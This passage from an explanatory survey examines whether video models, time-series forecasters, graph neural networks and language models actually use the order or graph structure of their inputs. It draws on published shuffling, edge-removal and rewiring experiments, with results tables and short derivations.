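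For comparison, Liu and colleagues removed the frames showing the crucial event from 300 of the videos. This lowered accuracy by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points, more than shuffling did on the full set. It also lowered accuracy on questions about whether something happened, from 17.5% to 5.0% for Qwen. The models were therefore using those frames to answer such questions, even though they didn't need the frames in order.

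### Chronology in single frames

Shuffling a video's frames often leaves some information about time, because the content of the frames can indicate their order. In a video of someone making a campfire, the frames with unburnt pine needles must come before those with flames, and the ashes come last. A visible clock or scoreboard reveals even more. Consecutive frames also tend to look alike, so a model could in principle put them back in sequence by matching similar ones, though this wouldn't show which end comes first.

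A model that answers correctly about shuffled frames may therefore be ignoring the order or inferring the original one, as with scrambled sentences. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) moved whole events instead of single frames to distinguish these possibilities. They took instructional videos with three to six steps, gave models a description of each step, and asked for the order in which the video showed them. Then they rearranged the steps in the video and asked again, with the new order as the correct answer.

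The table gives the share of videos for which each model got the complete order right, on two datasets. The last column gives the share for which the model repeated its first answer, among videos it ordered correctly at first and wrongly after the rearrangement.

| Model | Original order | Steps rearranged | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% / 27% | 1.8% / 2.7% | 86% / 78% |
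| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33% / 25% | 2.6% / 2.7% | 93% / 91% |
| GPT-4o | 41% / 36% | 2.1% / 1.7% | 80% / 84% |

GPT-4o, for instance, gave the usual order for the campfire video even when the ashes came first. The models evidently inferred a plausible order from what the frames showed, and the actual order in the video had little influence on their answers. In an ordinary shuffling test, the same behaviour would have looked like robustness, because the correct answer there is still the original order, which is normally also the plausible one.

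These models could still use the order of events in a video when its content gave no clue to that order. Ahn and colleagues joined unrelated clips of human actions, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, so that no order was more plausible than another. GPT-4o listed four such actions in the correct order 80% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 78%, compared with 85% for people. With eight actions, GPT-4o scored 52%, Gemini 59% and people 80%. Apart from a model they had trained for this task, the best open model they tested scored 23% with four actions and almost zero with eight.

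GPT-4o therefore can use the order of events and has learned to do so to some extent. In instructional videos, the order can mostly be inferred from common knowledge about how things are done, and when the order shown conflicts with that knowledge, GPT-4o usually goes with the common knowledge. The test with unrelated clips involves only the order of long, very different scenes, though, so it provides little evidence about finer distinctions, such as whether a door is opening or closing.

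### Forecasting

A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity consumption. A forecasting model takes the most recent $L$ values and predicts the next $T$. The values are the content and their order is the structure. A single number means little by itself, so one would expect order to matter more than it does for words or video frames.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, argued that the transformers then popular for this task made poor use of order. They compared five of them with very simple models. The simplest is

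$$\hat{x} = Wx ,$$

where $x$ contains the last $L$ values, $\hat{x}$ the $T$ predictions, and $W$ is a table of learned weights. Each prediction is a weighted sum of past values, with a separate weight for each time step, so the model uses order unless all the weights for a prediction are equal. On nine datasets, models of this kind usually had errors 20% to 50% lower than those of the best transformer. Most of the transformers also failed to improve when they received a longer stretch of the past.

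Zeng and colleagues then either shuffled all the input values or swapped the first half of the series with the second. On daily exchange rates, the full shuffle raised the linear model's squared error by an average of 27%, and swapping the halves raised it by 47%. The errors of three transformer networks, FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer, hardly changed in either case. On hourly data from electrical transformers, the full shuffle raised the linear model's error by 81%, FEDformer's by 73% and Autoformer's by 57%, while Informer's again barely changed.

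They concluded that transformers don't preserve temporal order well, and that some loss of it is inevitable because attention is permutation invariant. The results support the first claim for some models and datasets, but not the second. Position embeddings break the invariance, so a transformer can represent order, whether or not it learns to use it. Two of the three transformers also depended heavily on order in the electrical data. Both have special components for time series, such as one that separates a trend from regular cycles, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary attention. But their results show that a model based on the transformer design can learn to use order.

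### Why exchange rates offer little order to use

The transformers' steady errors on exchange rates look odd until one considers what a good forecast would be. Exchange rates behave roughly like a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} .$$

If the daily changes in a series are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the best forecast for any future day is today's value. Its expected squared error $h$ days ahead is $h\sigma^2$, the total variance of the changes in between. The order of past values therefore matters only for identifying the latest one.

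Suppose one model always predicts the last value it receives, and another predicts the average of all the values it receives. If both receive 96 past values and forecast 96 days ahead, their expected errors, in multiples of $\sigma^2$, are as follows.

| Forecast | In order | Shuffled | Halves exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value received | 96 | 143.5 | 144 |
| Average of all values | 127.5 | 127.5 | 127.5 |

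Shuffling puts a random value in the last position, on average 47.5 days old, and exchanging the halves puts a 48-day-old value there. The average of the values is the same in any order, so neither test changes the second model's error. That error stays the same only because the model never used the one useful piece of information, and its forecasts are a third worse than the first model's.

A linear model that spreads its weight over several recent values would fall between the two when the series is shuffled, because it would average values from all over the window. Exchanging the halves instead fills the recent positions with values about 48 days old. This may be why the exchange harmed the real linear model's forecasts more than the full shuffle did.

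The real data fit this account well. Zeng and colleagues included a forecast that just repeats the last value. For exchange rates 96 days ahead, its squared error was 0.081, the same as their best linear model's, while the best transformer's was 0.148. They suggest that the transformers had fitted sudden random changes in the training data and predicted trends that didn't exist. But the random walk is only an approximation. At 720 days, repeating the last value had an error of 0.823, higher than the best linear model's 0.643.

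Electricity consumption, by contrast, follows daily cycles. Repeating the last value gave an error of 1.588 at 96 hours, more than ten times the linear model's 0.140. Accurate forecasts depend on which values came from the same time of day, and a full shuffle destroys that information. Exchanging the halves of the input may preserve it. If the window covers 96 hours, each half is exactly two days long, so every value moves to a position for the same hour of the day. In the hourly data from electrical transformers, the exchange raised the linear model's error by only about 5%, compared with 81% for the full shuffle. Whether forecasting models appear to use order therefore depends on both the disturbance and the dataset, so testing only one of each can mislead.

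### Forecasters built on language models

Because language models are trained on long sequences of words, some researchers have hoped that they could also handle sequences of measurements. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined three forecasters, OneFitsAll and CALF, which use GPT-2, and Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA. Each forecaster converts the series into vectors, passes them through the language model, and converts the result into a forecast. They trained three simpler versions of each forecaster: one without the language model, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single small transformer block in its place.

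On 13 datasets with two measures of error each, at least one of three simpler versions without the language model did better than Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, than CALF in 22 and than OneFitsAll in 19. If all four versions of a forecaster were equally good, the best of the three simpler ones would win about three quarters of the time, or 19 or 20 comparisons out of 26. So the language model seems to have made no difference in OneFitsAll, and only Time-LLM did clearly worse with it. Starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones didn't harm the forecasts either.

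Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input. If the language models had improved how the forecasters processed sequences, shuffling should have reduced the accuracy of the forecasters that contained them more than that of the simpler versions, but it didn't. The forecasters could still have used order. In Time-LLM, for example, the last component has separate weights for each part of the series, much like Zeng and colleagues' linear model, so it can use order without the language model.

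One of the 13 datasets was of exchange rates. On it, the full forecasters' squared errors, averaged over the four forecast lengths, were 0.422 for Time-LLM, 0.388 for CALF and 0.357 for OneFitsAll. Repeating the last value had an average error of 0.344 in Zeng and colleagues' study. Of the 12 versions that Tan and colleagues trained, only OneFitsAll without its language model had a lower error than that, at 0.323. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different studies.

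## Do graph neural networks use the graph?

On several standard benchmarks, graph neural networks do as well or better when researchers delete every graph's edges or replace them with random ones. On others, they do much worse. Interpreting these results requires knowing how each change affects the network's calculations, because deleting the edges stops nodes from exchanging information, while random edges still let them exchange it.

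### What a layer computes without the real edges

In the message-passing layer introduced earlier, node $i$ gets the new vector

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j + b\Big),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. To classify a whole graph, such as a molecule, the network typically adds up the final vectors of all the nodes and computes a label from the total.

On an empty graph, no node has neighbours, so the layer reduces to $h_i' = \sigma(W_1 h_i + b)$. The network processes each node separately and adds up the results, which makes it a Deep Sets model.

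On a complete graph, every node is a neighbour of every other. If $T$ is the sum of all the node vectors, the layer becomes

$$h_i' = \sigma\big((W_1 - W_2) h_i + W_2 T + b\big).$$

The total $T$ is the same for every node and doesn't depend on the real edges, so this network is structure-blind too. But it can compare each node with the whole set, which is impossible on an empty graph. A network may therefore do better with complete graphs than with empty ones, although neither contains any structure.

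On a random graph where each possible edge exists with probability $p$, the message to node $i$ averages $p(T - h_i)$. The message is thus a weaker, noisier version of the one the node would receive on a complete graph.

Hydrogen cyanide and hydrogen isocyanide illustrate this. Both have one hydrogen, one carbon and one nitrogen atom, but the middle atom is carbon in the first and nitrogen in the second. Suppose each atom's only feature is its atomic number (1, 6 and 7).

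| Edges | Message to hydrogen | Message to carbon | Message to nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen cyanide (H–C–N) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Hydrogen isocyanide (H–N–C) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| One random draw (H–N only) | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Only the real edges distinguish the two molecules. The other rows are equally possible for both.

Some designs, such as the graph convolutional network (GCN), can't tell nodes apart on a complete graph. A GCN uses a single matrix for a node and its neighbours and takes a kind of average over them, so every node gets the same average when all nodes are connected. In *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning*, Qian, Expert and colleagues (2019) trained a GCN to sort the papers in the CORA citation network into seven topics. It was right 81.1% of the time with the real citations, 54.8% with none and 12.1% with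 a complete graph, which is no better than guessing.

### Baselines without edges

*A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) compared five graph networks with baselines that ignore graph structure, using nine benchmarks. Published scores had been hard to compare, partly because some papers reported accuracy on the data they had used to choose their settings. Errica and colleagues therefore gave all the models the same features and data splits, in more than 47,000 training runs. On three of the four chemical datasets, the baseline was a small network that received only the number of atoms or other units of each type. On the fourth, Enzymes, which has additional node features, it was a Deep Sets model.

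| Dataset | Task | Baseline | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| D&D | Is the protein an enzyme? | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Proteins | Is the protein an enzyme? | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| Enzymes | Which of six classes of enzyme is it? | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| NCI1 | Does the molecule inhibit cancer cells? | 69.8% | 80.0% |

Scores varied by several points between divisions of the data, so the baseline's lead on the first two datasets may be due to chance. Errica and colleagues note that a tie could mean either that the task doesn't need the graph or that it does and the networks fail to use it. They favoured the second explanation for these datasets because chemists know that a molecule's structure affects its properties.

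On NCI1, the baseline did clearly worse than the graph networks. Even with 10,000 hidden units and nothing to prevent overfitting, it could fit only about 67% of the training examples, while GIN, one of the graph networks, fitted nearly all. Atom counts therefore seem insufficient even for memorising the labels.

Nodes in the five social datasets have no features, so researchers often use each node's degree instead. This gives the baseline some information about the graph's structure, though not which nodes are connected. On IMDB-B, where the task is to tell from a network of actors whether their films are action or comedy, the baseline scored 50.7% without degrees and 70.8% with them. The best graph network scored 71.2%.

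Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also pointed out in 2023 that the baselines in such comparisons had a different design from the graph networks, so they may have done better for reasons unrelated to the edges. A cleaner test is to train the same network with and without edges. When they did this, the network still did better without edges on Proteins and Enzymes.

### Thirteen datasets with altered graphs

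Coupette and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general method for judging datasets, called RINGS. They made five altered versions of each of 13 popular datasets. Three versions kept the node features but replaced the graph with an empty, complete or random one. The other two kept the graph but replaced the features with random numbers or with a unique label for each node.

They tuned three standard designs on every version: GCN, GIN and GAT, which uses attention to weight a node's neighbours. For each design, they tried 64 combinations of settings, chose the best, and trained it 100 times with different random seeds and divisions of the data. They report 273 tuned models, but 13 datasets, six versions and three designs make only 234. A seventh version with blank features, on which the networks could not train, would account for the difference.

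Each version thus has a distribution of 100 scores for its best design. Two versions show *performance separability* if these distributions differ by more than chance would explain. Coupette and colleagues measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \big|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\big|,$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of runs that score at most $x$ on each version. If every run on one version beats every run on the other, $D$ is 1. To find out how large $D$ could be by chance, they pooled the scores, randomly divided them into two groups again and recalculated $D$, 10,000 times. They required a p-value below 0.01, with a correction for the number of comparisons within each dataset.

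If a task needs both structure and features, the original should beat all five altered versions. If it needs only structure, the original should beat the three versions with altered edges. If it needs only features, the original should beat the two versions with altered features.

The table gives the best design's average AUROC on eight of the datasets. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

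| Dataset | Original | Complete graph | Random graph | Empty graph | Node labels as features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 87.7 |
| MolHIV | 77.7 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 59.0 | 69.1 | 40.9 |
| NCI1 | 84.3 | 74.1 | 70.1 | 67.9 | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| Peptides | 59.1 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 44.7 |
| Enzymes | 82.8 | 81.1 | 75.8 | 84.0 | 73.0 | 53.4 |
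| D&D | 76.2 | 80.1 | 83.0 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Proteins | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Reddit-B | 84.6 | 81.7 | 87.5 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 79.7 |

Only COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1 met the expectations for a task that needs both structure and features, on both AUROC and accuracy. Peptides came close. AIDS, D&D, Proteins, Reddit-B and Reddit-M met none of the expectations.

On Enzymes, networks performed better with the empty graph than with the real one. The difference in AUROC was small and disappeared when Coupette and colleagues used another test statistic or a stricter threshold, but the difference in accuracy (61.5% against 57.2%) remained. On D&D, random graphs raised accuracy from 69.1% to 76.7%. They brought no such gain on Proteins, although it has the same task as D&D and largely the same proteins. The advantage on D&D therefore probably comes more from how researchers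 turned the proteins into graphs and features than from biology.

With 100 runs per version, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. On MolHIV, where networks predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, accuracy was "separably" higher on the original than on the altered versions, at 96.8% against at most 96.6%. Networks with random features scored 96.5%, evidently by labelling nearly every molecule inactive. Doing so doesn't raise AUROC, so the AUROC figures are better evidence that the bonds matter. The runs also reuse the same graphs, only 600 in Enzymes, so their average is precise for that collection but not for enzymes in general.

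The results for the social datasets are harder to interpret because the node features in COLLAB, Reddit and IMDB are the nodes' original degrees, and replacing the edges doesn't change them. A network given an "empty" Reddit graph should therefore still receive each node's original number of connections. If it performs well, the rest of the structure may be unnecessary, but this doesn't show that the degrees are. The random graphs also don't preserve degrees, so when they reduce performance, the cause could be the changed degrees or the loss of the finer pattern of connections. Rewiring the edges while preserving each node's degree would separate these effects.

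Coupette and colleagues retrained the networks on every version, so their results concern the datasets more than any one model. The tie on Proteins means that networks of these kinds can do equally well with or without the real edges, but a network trained on the real edges may still use them. The results on Enzymes and D&D suggest that the networks did use their edges, since a network that ignored them should have done equally well whichever edges it was given.

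Coupette and colleagues also propose a measure that involves no training. They calculate how far apart each pair of nodes is in the graph, $d_S$, and in their features, $d_F$, and scale both so that the largest distance is 1. Then

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big|d_S(i,j) - d_F(i,j)\big|$$

is high if the graph and the features arrange the $n$ nodes differently. It can't tell whether either arrangement helps with the task, but related measures can show that a dataset's graphs are too uniform to be interesting. In COLLAB, each graph consists of a physicist and their co-authors, so no two people are more than two steps apart. For this reason, Coupette and colleagues recommend retiring COLLAB even though it passed the other test. Of the 13 datasets, they would keep only MolHIV, NCI1 and Peptides for their present tasks.

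### Replacing bonds with a fixed pattern

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replaced each molecule's bonds with a Cayley graph, which follows a fixed algebraic rule that takes no account of the bonds. Every node has the same number of neighbours, and the type they used has few edges but still connects any two nodes by a short path. They trained three model designs on three molecular datasets, with the real bonds and with Cayley graphs, plus a Deep Sets model without edges. The task in MolBBBP is to predict whether a molecule can enter the brain from the blood, and in MolBACE whether it inhibits a particular enzyme. The table gives the average AUROC and standard deviation over three training runs.

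| Model | Edges | MolHIV | MolBBBP | MolBACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | None | 63.8 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 0.7 | 51.8 ± 2.9 |
| GraphConv | Real | 68.2 ± 1.8 | 64.1 ± 4.5 | 63.2 ± 4.6 |
| | Cayley | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 61.6 ± 4.5 | 56.9 ± 7.5 |
| GIN | Real | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 66.7 ± 1.3 | 53.4 ± 4.5 |
| | Cayley | 68.6 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 4.0 | 56.9 ± 12.4 |
| GAT | Real | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 66.6 ± 1.1 | 53.2 ± 1.3 |
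| | Cayley | 67.8 ± 3.5 | 60.3 ± 2.5 | 62.8 ± 4.8 |

They count the Cayley graph as matching or beating the real one in five of the nine comparisons. Its average was higher in only three, and the other two were near-ties on MolHIV. Three runs are far too few to establish a match when scores vary this much. For GraphConv on MolBBBP, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the advantage of the real bonds would run from about −8 to +13 points. The clearest differences on MolBBBP favour the real bonds.

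The MolHIV results seem to contradict RINGS, where MolHIV was among the datasets with the clearest benefit from structure. The table compares GIN's AUROC across studies, and the last column shows a Deep Sets model for the two papers led by Bechler-Speicher.

| Study | Real bonds | Regular replacement | Random graph | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupette and colleagues | 77.7 | 69.6 (complete) | 64.6 | 59.0 |
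| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, 2025 | 69.7 | 68.6 (Cayley) | – | 63.8 |
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, 2023 | 77.0 | – | – | 69.5 |

The scores for the two regular replacements are only a point apart. The studies' results differ mainly for the real bonds, where GIN scored about 8 points higher in the other two studies than in the 2025 one. The simplest explanation is that the networks in the 2025 study didn't learn to extract much from the bonds, perhaps because of their settings, so replacing the bonds lowered their scores only slightly. If so, MolHIV contains useful structure, and the small drop in score with Cayley graphs is specific to those networks.

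The result also depends on which graph replaces the real one. In RINGS, complete graphs did better than random ones on MolHIV, and random ones did better than empty ones. None of the three shows which atoms are bonded, but they differ in how easily information can travel between atoms. A network on a Cayley graph also benefits from easy travel between atoms, so its lead over Deep Sets on MolHIV isn't evidence that it uses molecular structure.

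In their 2025 paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend that every new benchmark report a well-tuned baseline that receives only the node features. The survey *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) repeats this advice for methods that alter a graph to improve the flow of information, because the gains from these methods may not depend on the original edges.

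### Learning to use edges that carry no information

A network can also rely on a graph that it should ignore. In the experiment by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues mentioned earlier, random edges lowered accuracy although the label depended only on the sum of the node features. Each graph had 20 nodes, with 128 random numbers per node. The network had about 16,000 parameters but at most 4,000 training examples, so many settings of the weights could fit the training data perfectly, and only some of them ignored the edges.

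To find out which ones training selects, they kept the nodes and labels and varied the edges. They used *regular* graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, and *stars*, in which one central node is connected to all the others. They also used graphs with edges drawn independently at random, and graphs grown by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Accuracy differed widely between them, so the network was using the edges. Accuracy was highest on regular graphs for every size of training set.

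They also found that the weights on the edges, $W_2$, were larger than those on the node's own features, $W_1$, on every kind of graph except the empty one. This includes regular graphs, so the network did not do well on those by learning small edge weights.

### Why regular graphs do less harm

The explanation is easiest to follow in a network with one layer, no nonlinear function and a single output number, whose sign is the predicted label. Let $x_i$ be the features of node $i$ and $d_i$ its number of neighbours. Each node sends its features to all its neighbours, so they enter the total $d_i$ times, and the output is

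$$f = w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i d_i x_i .$$

The correct rule needs only the first sum.

An earlier theorem describes which solution training tends towards in such a case. Among all the weights that classify the training examples correctly by a given margin, gradient descent favours those with the smallest $\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \lVert w_2\rVert^2$. On a regular graph where every node has $r$ neighbours, the output simplifies to

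$$f = (w_1 + r w_2) \cdot \sum_i x_i .$$

Suppose the task requires $w_1 + r w_2$ to equal some vector $v$. Ignoring the edges means setting $w_1 = v$ and $w_2 = 0$, at a cost of $\lVert v\rVert^2$. The cheapest solution is instead

$$w_1 = \frac{v}{1+r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r v}{1+r^2},$$

which costs only $\lVert v\rVert^2/(1+r^2)$. With ten neighbours per node, this is 101 times cheaper. The edges deliver every feature ten times over, so small weights on them have a large effect. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that training ends with $w_2 = r w_1$, and they observed this ratio in linear networks with one and two layers.

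The network thus relies heavily on the edges of a regular graph, but this does no harm because every node still counts equally. If the nodes have different degrees, the second sum gives some more weight than others for no good reason, so any reliance on the edges adds noise to the prediction.

The network's reliance on the graph becomes visible when the edges change. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a network on graphs with five neighbours per node, then tested it on graphs with the same features but different edges. Accuracy was 100% on regular graphs with 10 or 15 neighbours per node and on graphs with independent random edges. It was 98.0% and 93.2% on the two kinds of graph grown by preferential attachment, and 75.9% on stars. These differences follow from the formula. With $w_2 = 5w_1$, a node with $d$ neighbours counts in proportion to $1 + 5d$. In a star with 20 nodes, this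 is 96 for the centre and 6 for every other node, so the centre counts 16 times as much as each of the others.

Training on more regular graphs would not help, because the network makes no errors on them for training to correct. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that even with unlimited training data of this kind, the error on large stars is at least 25%. However, a network trained on regular graphs with one number of neighbours per node makes no errors on regular graphs with a different number, because the change affects only the scale of the output, not its sign.

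The proofs cover linear networks. In experiments with nonlinear ones, including GIN, GAT and a graph transformer, accuracy also depended on the uninformative edges.

In a last experiment, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues made real graphs more regular by adding edges between nodes with few neighbours, and marked the added edges so the network could tell them from the original ones. This raised the average score of all four designs they tested on all 11 datasets. On Proteins, GraphConv's score rose from 73.1% to 75.5%, above the 74.1% of a Deep Sets model. They conclude that the graphs in Proteins contain useful information, but that the network failed to use it when given the original graphs.

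The improvement may not come from regularity alone. New edges also shorten the paths between distant nodes, and accuracy on Proteins kept rising with more edges until the graph was complete. On Enzymes, the best network with added edges scored 64.0%, no better than the 64.2% of Deep Sets, which uses no edges.

### When neighbours help

Real edges can also reduce accuracy when the network cannot ignore them. Qian and colleagues compared two groups of Wikipedia articles, with links as edges and the frequencies of 100 common words as features. On topics such as mathematics and technology, a GCN's accuracy was 86.1% with the links and 79.6% without. On topics such as culture and society, it was 56.6% with the links and 65.9% without. A GCN mixes each node's features with its neighbours', which helps only if neighbours tend to belong to the same class. Qian and colleagues suggest that articles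 in the second group are less likely to link to others on the same topic.

They also rewired a growing share of the edges, approximately preserving each node's degree, and trained a new network each time. Accuracy had typically fallen to the level reached without any graph once about half the edges were rewired, and further rewiring lowered it below that level. A GCN applies the same matrix to a node's own features and its neighbours' features, so it can't give the neighbours zero weight while keeping the node's own features. The drop therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to prefer false links over the text.

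Averaging over neighbours can be useful even if each node has its own measurement. If $k$ neighbours have the same true value as a node and all $k+1$ measurements contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, their average has noise variance $\sigma^2/(k+1)$. If the true values differ, averaging also introduces error. Campagne and colleagues found in simulations that noisy local measurements are one condition under which neighbours improve a forecast.

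The gain from adding edges varied accordingly in their real data. It was small but consistent for the British feeders. For the electricity use of 319 individual clients, it was not consistently distinguishable from zero, and with the shorter of two training periods, giving each client's separate model the average of its neighbours made the forecasts worse. For 12 French regions, whose own past consumption already predicts their future consumption well, none of eight graph networks beat a single decision-tree model trained on all the regions together. Such data come without edges, so Campagne and colleagues had to construct them from distances or from similarities between the series. A poor result could therefore mean that neighbours are of no use or that these were the wrong neighbours.

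## Do language models use a graph or knowledge base they are given?

Many graphs have text at their nodes. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper with a title and abstract, and the edges are citations. A language model can often identify a paper's subject from the text alone, so it may gain little from the edges.

There are several ways to give a language model a graph. The simplest is to list a node's neighbours and their text in the prompt. A graph network can instead turn the graph into one or more vectors, which the language model takes in alongside the word tokens. The model can also query the graph, either by calling fixed tools such as "list this node's neighbours" or by writing code that runs on a table of nodes.

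A written description of a graph lists its nodes in an order that the graph itself doesn't have. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) reports that listing the same graph's nodes in a different order changed a language model's accuracy by up to 56.7 points, from 94.0% to 37.3%. A version of the model with built-in access to the graph gave the same answer in 11,997 of 12,000 cases. So a test of whether a model uses the graph must change the edges, not just the order of the nodes.

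### Neighbours compared with text alone

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, trained systems based on the language model Vicuna-7B to classify nodes in six graphs. They trained a separate system on each of three kinds of input. The first was only the node's own text, and the second added a random, unordered sample of its neighbours. The third arranged the neighbours in a fixed tree, with extra vectors to encode their positions.

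| Graph | Own text | Neighbours, unordered | Neighbours in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 85.4% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 77.7% | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| PubMed (papers) | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.6% |
| School (university web pages) | 91.1% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Roman Empire (words linked by grammar) | 62.2% | 59.7% | 48.6% |
| Amazon Ratings (products) | 40.4% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models largely treat graphs as unordered sets, and that encoding the structure is often unnecessary. The tree brought no clear benefit over the unordered sample on any graph. They call the unordered sample "structure-free", but the edges determine which nodes are in it. That sample beat the node's own text by 2 to 3 points on Cora and Citeseer, and by almost 4 on a larger graph of products. For predicting whether two nodes are linked, they compared only the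 two inputs with neighbours, so those results don't show what neighbours add to text.

They also compared preparing the language model's input with graph networks and with an ordinary network that processes each node separately. The ordinary network averaged 76.3% on node classification, while the three graph networks averaged 67% to 68%. The gap came almost entirely from the School and Roman Empire datasets, where linked nodes often belong to different classes. On Cora and Citeseer, the best graph network scored about a point higher than the ordinary network. On molecules tested against HIV, every version scored about 96.8%, again hardly better than labelling every molecule inactive.

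### Shuffling the adjacency matrix

Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts*, found that shuffling the edges had a much larger effect. They used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini without further training, and gave it access to other nodes' text and known labels. They randomly shuffled the adjacency matrix, which records the links between nodes, while preserving every node's text and the overall distribution of degrees. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after shuffling for four of the seven graphs they tested.

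| What the model can use | Cora | ArXiv | Cornell | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own text only | 64.2 → 64.2 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 81.6 → 81.6 | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Prompt with direct neighbours | 81.9 → 58.1 | 73.8 → 61.5 | 81.4 → 74.3 | 68.3 → 60.3 |
| Prompt with neighbours up to two steps away | 83.4 → 44.5 | 74.3 → 47.2 | 84.2 → 60.1 | 69.4 → 45.1 |
| Tools | 74.0 → 56.2 | 67.5 → 59.8 | 91.3 → 72.4 | 68.3 → 58.1 |
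| Code | 85.2 → 56.5 | 74.4 → 59.1 | 92.7 → 72.9 | 71.8 → 58.8 |
| Label propagation (no language model) | 76.6 → 13.3 | 68.0 → 3.9 | 41.7 → 30.5 | 37.3 → 13.1 |

Scores for text alone stayed steady, so a change in the test nodes or the model did not cause the drops. Label propagation predicts a node's label from the known labels around it, using only those labels and the edges. Its accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing on most graphs, so the shuffle did remove the useful information. The degree distribution stayed the same, so a change in the number of edges can't explain the drops either.

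However, the drops in score after shuffling exaggerate how much the real edges help. On Cora, the model with code scored 21 points higher than with text alone. Shuffling lowered its score by almost 29 points, to 8 points below text alone, because the false neighbours misled it. On Cornell, adding direct neighbours to the prompt didn't improve the score, but shuffling them lowered it by 7 points, so the model was using edges that didn't help it.

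In a similar case, the system in *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) scored 74.83% on Citeseer with the correct graph, 74.35% with text alone and 73.11% with neighbours taken from unrelated samples. The correct graph added only about half a point to the text-only score, and most of the drop with unrelated neighbours was harm caused by adding them. The paper nevertheless treats the 73.11% score as proof that the system's gains depend on real structure.

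Finkelshtein and colleagues found that deleting all the edges, unlike shuffling them, left the model with code accurate if the nodes' text was intact, because it could look up other labelled nodes in the table. The toy classifier with weights (0.4, 0.6) likewise didn't need the structure but made mistakes when the structure was false.

The positive control was to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes in random graphs of 50 nodes. When the model could write code, it made no errors. When it had only a prompt describing nodes up to two steps away, it was right for distances of one and two but unreliable beyond that. The task requires the edges, but with code, the language model only has to write a standard search program, and the computer follows the edges.

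### Why the studies disagree

*Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the difference. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on written descriptions of four graphs that both other studies also used. The table shows accuracy with only a node's own text and after adding neighbours. The results from Wang and colleagues are for the 8-billion-parameter model and include neighbours up to two steps away, while those from the other studies include only direct neighbours.

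| Graph | Xu and colleagues (trained) | Wang and colleagues (trained) | Finkelshtein and colleagues (untrained, with labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.4 → 88.6% | 77.3 → 89.7% | 64.2 → 81.9% |
| PubMed | 94.8 → 94.8% | 92.4 → 95.2% | 89.2 → 91.3% |
| ArXiv | 74.5 → 75.4% | 65.6 → 76.0% | 68.1 → 73.8% |
| Products | 80.1 → 83.9% | 73.7 → 84.5% | 70.0 → 82.2% |

With neighbours, the two trained systems score within about a point of each other on every graph, so they differ mainly in how well they do without them. The comparison is rough because the studies divided the data and represented the text differently, but it suggests that neighbours help a lot when a system doesn't extract enough from a node's own text and add little otherwise.

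The labels of neighbouring nodes also affect accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model scored 43.4% on Cora from a paper's own text, 58.4% with the text of its direct neighbours, and 83.0% when it also received those neighbours' known labels. Much of the benefit that a model gets from edges without fine-tuning may therefore come from the neighbours' labels. Xu and colleagues supplied only descriptions of the nodes.

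Training may also explain the opposite results for university web pages. Xu and colleagues' system did worse with neighbours on School, which combines pages from Cornell, Texas, Washington and Wisconsin. Finkelshtein and colleagues tested the four universities separately. With direct neighbours, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 71.4% on Texas, rose less on Washington and Wisconsin, and did not rise on Cornell. School has only 872 pages, perhaps too few for a system to learn when to ignore a neighbour.

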